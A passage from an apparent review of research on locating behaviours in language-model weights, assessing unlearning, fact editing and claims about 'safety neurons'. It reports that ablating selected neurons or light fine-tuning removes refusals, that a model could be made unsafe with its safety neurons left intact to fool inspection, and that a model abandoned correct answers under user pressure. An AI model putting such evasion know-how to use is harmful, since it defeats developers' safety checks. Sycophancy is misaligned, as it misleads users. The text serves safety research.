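Noise is the most damaging because the region then depends on which examples were sampled. SNIP and Wanda used only 128 requests per dataset, so larger samples might improve their agreement. A sharp cutoff makes noise look worse because IoU treats a weight that just misses the top 1% the same as one that ranks last. When Li and colleagues enlarged SNIP's regions in Llama-2-7B from 1% to 9% of the weights, the IoU rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Ten regions would overlap by chance at practically zero IoU at either size, so near misses may explain some of the original disagreement.

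Differences due to calibration data are harder to judge. Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs or violence. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. However, there were only ten pairs of datasets, and the correlation for SNIP on the smaller Llama model could be due to chance. For the neuron method, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

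If a model uses partly different weights to refuse requests about drugs and cybercrime, a good score should find a different region for each, and it would be a mistake to call either one *the* safety region. If two datasets differ only in their wording, however, finding different regions counts against the score. The aphasia searches depended heavily on their data, since each used a single answer. Removing the heads they found usually damaged the model's answers to other prompts too, but the specific type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 such answers.

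When two parts of a model are redundant, like u and v in the toy model, repeated mask searches can disagree about which one matters even though each is sufficient. Li and colleagues suggest that refusals may be similarly redundant, with other neurons taking over when a safety region is frozen. An overlap score can't test this. A researcher would have to graft two candidate regions separately to check that each produces refusals, then revert them in the fine-tuned model to see whether the refusals disappear only when both are reverted.

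## Does finding a place predict what changing it will do?

To help someone correct a fact, delete a skill or protect a model's refusals, a score must be stable, and it must also pick out a region where an intervention works better than the same intervention would in another region of the same size. Many studies check a location by intervening only there. Hase and Bansal point out that a successful edit at the suggested place doesn't show that success rises with the score, that the edit had to be there, or that another place would have been worse.

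### Overwriting a fact

Hase and Bansal made this comparison for facts learned in pretraining. They chose 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly, and ran causal tracing on each, scrambling the subject's name and restoring the activity of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. Then they edited the fact with ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They tried the edit at nine different layers and scored it by

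rewrite score = (p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

Tracing measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back when a layer's activity is restored. This barely predicted how well rewriting a fact at that layer would work. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

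These figures are less decisive than they look. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so any localization score had little variation to predict. The last layer probably accounts for most of the variation that the choice of layer explained.

Better evidence comes from further experiments that combined four editing methods with four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One goal copied the tracing set-up almost exactly by training the model to give the right answer when the name was scrambled. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

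This may be because the layers add to a running total. If five layers each add 2 to the logit for "Spain", an edit that makes a sixth layer add 15 to the logit for "Sweden" changes the answer without changing the other five. Hase and Bansal hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

### Deleting a fact

Finding the right place might matter more for deletion, which aims to remove the old answer and not just outweigh it. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The goal was to make two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, forget 10% of the answers and keep the rest. Three published localization methods each picked 10% of the neurons, and unlearning could change only those neurons' outgoing weights.

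A random 10% of neurons did better than all three methods in both models. Scores are the area under a curve that plots how much the model retains against how much it forgets during unlearning. In the OLMo model, random neurons scored 0.582 and the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542. In the Llama model, random neurons scored 0.529 and the best method scored 0.525, a gap too small to mean much.

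The three methods may simply have picked the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment with a known location:

1. Train the whole model on the answers it should keep.
2. Choose 10% of the neurons at random and teach the model the other answers by changing only their outgoing weights.
3. Unlearn those answers by changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

They used four unlearning methods, which variously make the unwanted answers less likely, treat them as rejected answers in preference training, or scramble the model's internal activity on them. Higher scores are better:

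| Unlearning method | Llama, true neurons | Llama, other neurons | OLMo, true neurons | OLMo, other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true neurons did better in four of the eight comparisons, and no difference was close to statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five runs per comparison are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the largest average advantage for the true neurons was only 0.007.

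Ordinary unlearning trains only on the model's final output, so it might not use the information in a correct location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the neurons to match the output of each feed-forward layer in the model from step 1, which had never seen the unwanted answers. Training the other neurons worked about as well as training the true ones. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so if learning a fact added 0.3 to the sum through neuron A, changing neuron B to contribute −0.3 on the same sentence cancels it.

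But what was learned in neuron A is still there, so the fact could return on a sentence that activates A but not B. A correct location may matter more for how long a deletion lasts than for how well it works at first. In the relearning test by Boglioni and colleagues, a correct location helped with email addresses but not with phone numbers. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly argues for editing the layers where a model looks up a fact. If an edit changes only the later parts that turn this information into an answer, the information is still in the running total, and an attacker might find another way to extract it.

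The result may also depend on the size of the regions. A random 10% of all neurons includes many in every layer, but a much smaller region might not contain enough active neurons to cancel a fact. The experiment also doesn't show whether choosing the right layer matters, because both regions covered every layer.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap between finding a fact and knowing where to remove it. They planted 36 invented facts in known sets of weights, and a localization score identified the right set almost perfectly (AUC 0.981). But unlearning a fact where it was stored was the better choice in only 17 of the 36 cases. Always training a low-rank adapter, regardless of the score, would have been the better choice in 35.

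Their alternative is to score the planned change instead of the stored fact. For each group of weights, they multiply the update that the unlearning method would make by the gradients of several losses. This predicts how much the update would help the model forget, how much it would damage text the model should keep, and how much it would disturb neutral text:

score = (predicted forgetting − worst predicted damage)/(predicted disturbance + a small constant)

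The calculation resembles multiplying the gradient by the weight difference, except that it uses a weight change that hasn't happened yet. With two unlearning methods, NPO and its simplified version SimNPO, regions chosen this way and revised during unlearning gave better average results than rival regions in all six comparisons on *LACUNA*. With another unlearning method, several rival regions that stayed fixed did better. The best region also depends on how someone intends to change it. For the same data, the regions chosen for NPO and SimNPO had an IoU of only about 0.14, so deleting a fact with either method would not work equally well from one shared region.

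### Maps that go out of date

Researchers usually locate the region of a model responsible for a behaviour before training and then train only that region, which assumes that the same region will still matter as the weights change. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption in their study of how attention and feed-forward components shift during fine-tuning. They identified 800 weight matrices that a 7-billion-weight model used for a task, then fine-tuned only those matrices on that task while trying to preserve the model's performance on another.

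On arithmetic, training the 800 selected components worked better than training the whole model. But training 800 random components, with the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices, worked about as well as training the selected ones. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for both selected and random components.

They argue that fine-tuning moves a task onto components that the original map leaves out, and that freezing those components blocks the move. To check this, they fine-tuned the whole model, located the task in the fine-tuned model, then went back to the starting weights and trained only the components on the new map. On arithmetic, this clearly improved accuracy on both the new task and the one the model had to preserve. The result supports their explanation, but the method isn't a practical remedy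 because the whole model must be fine-tuned first to find out which components to train. They propose developing methods that predict the later map from the earlier model.

Gradients may be a starting point, since they show which way the next training step will push each weight. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the components to train. In the table, drift is the total change in how strongly each connection affects the output.

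| Method for choosing components | Arithmetic: drift | Arithmetic: accuracy | Pronouns: drift | Pronouns: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 1.27 | 73% | 3.27 | 91% |
| Repeated ablation (ACDC) | 1.42 | 71% | 4.66 | 88% |
| Learned mask | 1.55 | 74% | 3.69 | 84% |

The gradient estimate had the least drift on both tasks, and two other gradient methods had similarly low drift on arithmetic (1.29 and 1.31). The learned mask had the most drift on arithmetic but also the highest accuracy. Two methods based on intervening in the model preserved slightly less of the other task, at 22% and 23% compared with 25% or 26% for the gradient and circuit methods. But these two also edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning them, so the difference could come from either where they changed the model or how they changed it.

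Chen and colleagues think localization seemed to work in earlier research because most of it concerned facts, which depend more on the slower-moving feed-forward layers. They compared unlearning hazardous biology with unlearning a skill, continuing a repeated pattern. Unlearning in the located region gave an error rate of 73.6% on the unwanted biology questions, against 71.6% for a random region. For the skill, the rates were 95.5% and 95.2%. The located region's advantage was larger for biology, as they expected, but two percentage points are weak support for a general rule about facts and skills, especially since Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from knowing exactly which neurons held a set of facts.

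It is also unclear how often using an old map does real harm. Qian and colleagues paused unlearning partway through and tried replacing up to 10% of the region. In twelve tests with one unlearning method, this improved the result six times and made no difference six times. The procedure keeps the old region whenever that does best, so it could hardly have made the result worse. The average gain was 0.165 but the median was 0.0025, because a few tests improved a lot and most improved little or not at all.

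### Where the location did help

The grafting experiments by Nief and colleagues are among the best evidence that a location can predict how an intervention will affect newly fine-tuned facts. The team found two routes to the name of an actor's co-star and looked for the parts responsible for the route at the last word. They trained one model on facts stated in both directions and another on facts stated in only one. Language models trained on "A starred with B" usually can't complete "B starred with", so the second model had learned the form of the sentence but not the answer.

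At the last word, copying only the feed-forward weights and the attention output matrices from the first model into the second worked almost as well as copying all the attention and feed-forward weights. In two of the models, copying these parts in just the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. The two-route pattern also appeared after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about 20 real films, although each route was weaker on its own.

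Editing a fact is harder than grafting, because grafting copies weight values that fine-tuning has already found, while editing requires finding new ones. These experiments don't show that training the located weights would work better than training others. The grafts also switch between old and new weights from word to word, which a permanent edit can't do.

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed localization with retraining in two 8-billion-weight models, Qwen and Llama. They built sets of 100 mathematics problems, with each set provoking one kind of mistake, such as miscalculating an average after dropping the lowest score. For each set, they learned a mask that switched off rows of the feed-forward matrices until the model answered correctly. In Qwen, switching off less than 0.5% of the rows raised accuracy from at most 4% to between 76% and 94%.

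For two sets per model, Liu and colleagues also tried ten random masks with the same number of rows in each matrix as the learned masks. The random masks averaged between 0% and 13.5%, while the learned ones scored 90% to 95%. The gap is large, but the control is hard to interpret because they say they put the random masks through the same optimization as the learned ones. If that optimization could choose new rows, it is odd that it never found good ones from a random start. If it couldn't, there was little to optimize.

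Much of the gain also depended on wording. The masks had been trained on four in five of the problems. When Liu and colleagues rephrased the problems without changing the mathematics, the same masks raised accuracy by an average of only 15 points in Qwen and 46 in Llama. As with other learned masks, the search may have created part of the improvement instead of finding the cause of the mistakes.

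They then retrained only the rows chosen for a mixed set of errors, about 1.5% of the total. Qwen's accuracy on a standard school mathematics test rose from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% for an ordinary adapter, and Llama's rose from 73% to 77%. The adapter lowered Llama's accuracy to 50%, which suggests its training settings were poor, so it is a weak baseline. On medical questions, the repair corrected about 80% of the selected mistakes but changed the score on a general medical test by at most one point.

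The retraining experiment had no random control, although a control would be most useful there. Retraining randomly chosen rows might have repaired the errors just as well, since training random weights worked for Lu and colleagues in a Llama model of the same size.

A small 2026 experiment dealt more directly with safety. A researcher gave the same questions to a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and to the clean model it came from. As the fine-tuned model ran, the researcher copied the activity of selected parts of the clean model into it. A search over 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward layers selected 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. Another language model, which was not told which version wrote each answer, judged 27 of 36 held-out answers safe with the 17 heads copied, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the clean one.

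The effect is too large to be chance, but the sample is too small to show whether the patched model is as safe as the clean one. The 95% confidence interval for the share of safe answers runs from about 59% to 86%. The experiment also used only one random seed. Copying 17 random parts moved a multiple-choice safety score by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the selected heads, but the judge didn't rate any written answers from that control. Just putting three safe example answers in the prompt gave 23 safe answers out of 36. The method also worked on a Llama model after the researcher loosened one search setting, raising the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

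Fine-tuning probably did not make its main changes in these 17 heads. The researcher describes the adapter as acting on the feed-forward layers, and the parts it changed most were not the ones whose activity had the most effect (rank correlation −0.17). Copying a head's activity also brings in whatever the clean model computed in earlier layers, so the heads may only pass on a result computed in other parts. If their weights are nearly the same in both models, copying the weights instead of the activity would change almost nothing.

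In the same experiment, the conclusion depended on how success was measured. The researcher added the average difference in activity between the two models to the clean model's activity. On the multiple-choice score, the clean model's preference for safe answers fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, as if the bad behaviour had transferred completely. But 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 after adding a random difference of the same size.

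### Reasoning back from an intervention

Conversely, researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that the behaviour was located where they edited. The toy model y = p × min(1, u + v) shows how this inference can be wrong. Suppose fine-tuning raised u from 0 to 1 and left v at 0, so the new behaviour is due to u alone. Setting v to −1 makes the sum zero and removes the behaviour, although v did not contribute to it. The unlearning experiments with the wrong neurons probably succeeded in much the same way.

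A failed edit also doesn't show that a region is irrelevant. Reverting u alone fails when v is also 1, even though u is a right place to edit. GPT2-XL behaved somewhat like this in the grafting experiments. It has a route to the answer at the last word, but when pretrained weights were used at that word, its accuracy was much higher than that of the other three models, apparently because it could rely more on the route through the first actor's name.

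The more freely an intervention can set weights, the less its success shows about where fine-tuning changed the model. Retraining can set v to −1, or to any other value that lowers the loss, so it can succeed almost anywhere that has enough weights. Reversion only restores pretrained values, so it can't create a new cancelling signal. In the first example, reverting v does nothing because fine-tuning never changed it, while reverting u removes the behaviour. Reversion is therefore the better test of where fine-tuning made a change, even when retraining is the better way to remove the behaviour.

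## Can these scores support claims about where safety or values are stored?

Papers on AI safety often draw broader conclusions from localization scores than papers on facts or arithmetic do. They find a safety region and suggest that protecting it will keep the model safe. Most of their evidence is about refusals, which are only part of safety and a smaller part of what people mean by a model's values.

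### Evidence for a small safety region

To refuse a request, a model has to understand it and write a coherent reply, so the weights that score highest on refusals include many that it needs for any text. Wei and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024 with two chat versions of Llama 2. When they set the highest-scoring weights to zero, the 7-billion-weight model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tests also fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would give about 38%, so the model had also lost nearly all the ability those tests measure.

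Their solution was to take a set difference, keeping only the weights that rank high for refusals and not for ordinary instructions. Li and colleagues later used the same method when they compared datasets. Setting fewer than 3% of the model's weights to zero, all selected by this method, raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 0 to over 90%, while its accuracy stayed above 50%. A fall to 50% would still remove about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing, but refusals clearly declined much more than general ability.

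Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tried to restore safety instead of removing it. They trained three models, each with about 7 billion weights, to prefer harmless answers and measured how much this changed the activity of each feed-forward neuron. Then, as the versions without that training wrote answers, the researchers replaced the activity of the 20,000 neurons that had changed most, 3% to 6% of the total, with activity from the safety-trained version.

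Another model scored how harmful the answers were. The published scores imply that copying recovered 81% to 102% of the improvement from safety training on one set of harmful requests, and 71% to 82% on another. Copying with the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. Five training runs with different seeds led to sets of neurons that overlapped by over 95%.

This result is less general than it looks because the training method could change only a multiplier on each feed-forward neuron's activity. Anything the models learned therefore had to act through those neurons. Chen and colleagues say they don't know how ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, would affect the result.

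Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for rows and columns of weight matrices that strongly affected a layer's output on every harmful request in a set. Li and colleagues, who included this method in their overlap comparison, call it SafeNeuron. (A 2026 defence by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) has the same name but works differently.) Switching off about 0.5% of the neurons had a large effect on how often the models answered harmful requests:

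| Model | Intact | Random neurons off | Selected neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |

Average accuracy on two ordinary tests fell by only 1 to 3 points.

The result was less clear in *When Thinking Backfires*, a study of mathematics training by Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025). They investigated why training models to reason can make them more willing to help with harmful requests. They reworded harmful requests so that models would clearly refuse them, then found the neurons that became more active. Setting those neurons to zero raised the share of harmful answers by 13.26 percentage points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.19 points. But zeroing the selected neurons also reduced mathematics accuracy by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for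 random neurons. The selected neurons evidently matter for mathematics as well as refusals.

### Evidence against it

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing weights chosen by their refusal scores would protect refusals during later fine-tuning, as it should if refusals depend on a few weights. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on ordinary instructions, which can weaken refusals even when none of the examples is harmful. After 50 examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests, whether 48% of the weights were frozen or none were. Freezing 67% lowered the failure rate only to 85%. Freezing helped more after 10 examples, when the failure rate was 34% with 48% of the weights frozen and 53% with none frozen. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights, much as setting v to −1 cancelled a frozen u in the toy model.

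A safety region might instead be a set of directions. A direction is a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights, so two behaviours could share every weight and still use different directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each model, they took the released version or a version they had trained on safe answers, subtracted the pretrained weights, and extracted the main directions of change. They then fine-tuned these safer models on mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along those directions.

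Changes along these directions affected both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than changes along random directions did. Removing the directions from a weight change that mixed the two reduced both. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured which weight changes used the most similar directions. In the released models, harmful training and mathematics training overlapped most, although one would expect the largest overlap between safety training and harmful training, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions.

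Some of the paper's results are less clear. In the largest Qwen model, after training on mathematics with some harmful answers mixed in, keeping a quarter of the main directions gave a harmfulness score of 1.56 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.40 for random directions. Accuracy in mathematics was 75% for both. A gap in harmfulness but not in accuracy might be a trace of something specific to safety, although full fine-tuning had raised accuracy only from 74% to 81%, which left little room for accuracy to differ. The method also concentrates on the largest changes and could miss a small one that affects only refusals. The word "linearly" in the paper's title is therefore an important limit on its conclusion.

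A third objection is that a region can control how a model refuses without controlling whether it does. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) searched a Qwen model with 4 billion weights for neurons that favour opening words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure", and selected 50 of its 350,208 feed-forward neurons. Setting these to zero cut the refusal words' lead by 57% on 200 harmful prompts not used for selection, while zeroing 50 control neurons changed it by 0.2%. Two random halves of the selection data also agreed on 47 of the 50 neurons, so the region is very well supported by the field's standards.

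Liu and colleagues then examined the model's answers to 520 harmful prompts. In 57% of cases, a stock refusal had become a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 18% had become hedged or unclear. Only three answers gave harmful help, and all three included disclaimers. They conclude that the neurons control the refusal template, and that whatever else stops the model from helping is located elsewhere.

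In a smaller test in the same paper, the same kind of ablation switched the response from refusal to compliance on 12 of 14 prompts. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the smaller test counted warnings as compliance. The effect also varies by model. Ablating 50 neurons reduced the lead by 39% in a small Llama model but had no effect in Gemma 2.

This matters for the earlier removal studies because Wei and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if it lacked standard refusal phrases, and Zhao and colleagues also relied on keywords. By this measure, a model that replaced every refusal with a stern warning could look completely unsafe. We can't infer that this happened in the Llama models, which were trained differently. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade how harmful each answer was, so the increase they found is harder to explain by wording alone.

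### How supporters of localization can reply

A defender of the safety region could answer that ablation tests what the current model needs in order to refuse, so the finding is still correct for that model even if later fine-tuning creates another route. This is a good defence of the location, but it means we can't expect freezing the region to be enough.

The results on protection also conflict. Zhao and colleagues strengthened refusals by training only those safety neurons that ordinary tasks don't use. After later training on school mathematics, a Llama model prepared this way answered 26% of harmful requests, compared with 41% without the preparation. For Mistral, the figures were 41% and 79%. These reductions are substantial but far from full protection. Training an equal number of random neurons would show how much of the benefit depended on which neurons were trained. Li and colleagues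 present their low overlap figures as a test of consistency and say the figures don't refute the methods' effectiveness in particular settings.

Several groups accept that refusals depend on a small part of the network and treat this as a fault to repair. Their defences disable that part during training and teach the model to refuse without it. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search for important neurons during training, because new neurons take over. The paper reports that attacks almost never succeeded against three models trained this way. Wang and colleagues freeze the located neurons during preference training so that the model has to develop other ways to refuse. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) combines masks over chosen neurons with random dropout.

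In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) apply the idea to directions in a model's activity. In each round they find a direction the model needs for refusing, remove it along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse again. Across six types of attack, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts.

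These defences are probably the best practical argument for localization. A location that helps someone build a sturdier model has some value even if it is neither unique nor exact. But switching off random neurons during training could also make a model sturdier, so a fair test would compare these defences with that. Gao and colleagues choose neurons by how well their activity separates harmful from harmless requests, which may identify the neurons that recognize harm instead of those that produce refusals.

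If such a defence works, localization scores become less informative. Suppose training adds a third route to the toy model, so that y = p × min(1, u + v + w), with every weight equal to 1. Removing any one or two of u, v and w then has no effect. Similarly, if a model had many independent routes to a refusal, each route would have an ablation score near zero. Someone who expected a small safety region might mistake the most robust model for the one with the least safety training.

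### From a high score to a safe model

The claim that guarding a region keeps a model safe depends on several smaller claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the region | Evidence it needs | Where the evidence often stops |
|---|---|---|
| It scores highly on refusals | Scores on ordinary text and on other sets of refusals | One set of harmful requests |
| The model needs it to refuse | Ablation, matched random regions, and graders who read whole answers | A count of refusal phrases |
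| Post-training changed it | Copying and reverting its weights between the pretrained and released models | Scores from the released model alone |
| It stores a value | Similar effects on many choices that don't involve refusing | Harmful requests |
| Guarding or watching it keeps the model safe | Tests after new fine-tuning and in new situations, with random regions for comparison | Ablation of the original model |

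The removal studies by Wei, Zhao, Yan and their colleagues support the claim in the second row with varying success. They can't establish the third because they zero parts of the finished model, and post-training may have left those parts unchanged, like p in the toy model. Liu and colleagues think something like this is common. They propose that post-training changes attention weights to send signals through existing feed-forward neurons.

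Chen and colleagues did compare models before and after safety training, and found a problem for the fourth row. When they repeated the search on models trained to be helpful, about 15,000 of the 20,000 neurons were the same as those found for safety. Copying the helpful model's activity into the safe model at the shared neurons made the safe model more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. The same neurons therefore supported either behaviour, depending on how active they were. A list of neurons doesn't record how active they are, so it is a poor description of where one value is stored.

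### Refusals, recognition of harm and values

Recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing it are different abilities. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head in Llama 2, and the classifiers for more than half of the 1,024 heads separated harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But ablating the heads with the most accurate classifiers affected refusals less than ablating weights chosen by the set difference, when both reduced general accuracy by the same amount. Many heads therefore carried information about harm, including some that refusals hardly depended on.

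Yan and colleagues found a similar separation in a Qwen model that can reason at length before it answers. Harmful and harmless requests produced clearly different activity whether or not the reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the activity also differed depending on whether the model was going to refuse, but with reasoning on, the signals for refusing and complying overlapped during the reasoning, so an observer could no longer use them to predict what the model would do.

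This can be true even though Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activity along largely the same directions. Two groups of prompts could share 99 of 100 directions and still differ perfectly along the last one, even if it accounts for little of the activity. But a reliable difference like this wouldn't mean that the model processes the two groups in separate places.

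Refusals may not be a single behaviour either. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prompts about suicide, only 66% of the neurons matched those for harmful requests in general. The most important neuron for general refusals wasn't among the top 500 for suicide. Zhao and colleagues compared five languages and found that the safety neurons for any two typically overlapped by less than 30%. A region found with English requests about weapons may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds to a Thai speaker in distress.

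A value in the wider sense would have to affect choices that look nothing like refusals. For example, a model can refuse every harmful request and still hide its own mistakes from the user. Some experiments go beyond refusals. Liu and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, in a Qwen model with 2 billion weights. Under repeated pressure, the model gave up a correct answer 36.7% of the time, and ablating 20 neurons reduced this to 0%. An experimenter who stopped there might have reported that those neurons were the location of dishonest agreement.

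But the same ablation made the model worse at correcting false claims that a user made only once. Doubling the activity of 10 of the neurons raised its rate of factual correction from 52% to 88% on 200 questions. Liu and colleagues describe the neurons as a circuit for second-guessing, which is useful when the user is wrong and harmful when the model should stick to its answer. These neurons therefore store neither honesty nor sycophancy.

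A researcher who claims that a region stores honesty would need tests that have little in common except that they require honesty. The model might have to admit a bug in its own code, describe the faults of a product it is advertising, and report that an experiment failed. The honest answer should be "yes" in some cases and "no" in others, so that a region that only makes the model disagree wouldn't pass. Reverting the region should make the model less honest in all of the tests without affecting its ability to tell true statements from false ones. Even then, the result would show only that the region affects honest behaviour in those situations, which leaves open whether a value is anything more than that.

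### Mistakes with practical consequences

A developer who trusts a safety region might freeze it, let customers fine-tune the rest of the model, and skip a full safety test afterwards. This could go badly. In the freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples was enough to undo most refusals. Chen and colleagues also warn that someone might deliberately make a model unsafe while leaving its safety neurons intact, so that a developer who inspected those neurons would find nothing wrong.

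Monitoring has a different weakness, which is that most of its alarms can be false when harmful answers are rare. Chen and colleagues trained a detector to read the safety neurons just before a model answers and predict whether the answer will be harmful. Its accuracy averaged 79.4% across four sets of prompts it hadn't seen. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 answers are harmful and the detector is equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones. It would catch about 79 harmful answers, miss 21, and raise about 2,040 false alarms. It could still be useful as a filter before a more careful check, but it couldn't guarantee that harmful answers are caught.

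The monitor might also measure the wrong thing. If it measures recognition of harm, it can flag a harmful request, but in a model like the reasoning Qwen it can't predict whether the model will refuse. Yan and colleagues instead tried to track the loss of safety during mathematics training by measuring how activity in the selected neurons shifted. Across four models, their measure had an average correlation of 0.65 with the rise in harmful answers, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. In one model the correlation was only 0.30, and in another it was 0.71, but random neurons reached 0.68. A developer wouldn't know in advance whether the measure would be reliable for their model.

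The remaining danger is wrongly concluding that a value is absent or gone. Someone who measures safety by counting refusal phrases could decide that a model has no safety left when it has only stopped saying "Sorry". It is worse to conclude wrongly that a harmful trait is gone. Someone might ablate a region linked to deception, see no deception in 30 tests, and announce that it has been removed. Zero cases in 30 tests is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, even if the tests represent ordinary use perfectly. If the model has a second route to deception that the tests don't trigger, the true rate could be much higher in the situations that matter.

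### What a careful report would state

Readers can judge a claim about a safety region only if the paper names the models before and after post-training and states whether the scores used both. The paper should describe the calibration data, including its languages and types of harm, and report how much the regions from different datasets and training seeds overlap. It should compare the region with random regions of the same size in the same layers. It should also test the intervention on new prompts, show examples of whole answers, and measure the damage to ordinary abilities.

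*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses stronger controls in models that read both images and text. A classifier first narrows the search to about 1,000 neurons. The researchers then mean-ablate each one and compare the effects with those of ablating 300 control neurons spread across the layers in the same proportions. They also correct for the number of tests and repeat the search to look for backup neurons.

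Careful wording would also keep people from exaggerating a claim as they repeat it. The Qwen experiment supports the claim that zeroing 50 neurons turned most of the model's stock refusals into warnings or unclear answers, but not the more striking claim that the model's safety is in those neurons.
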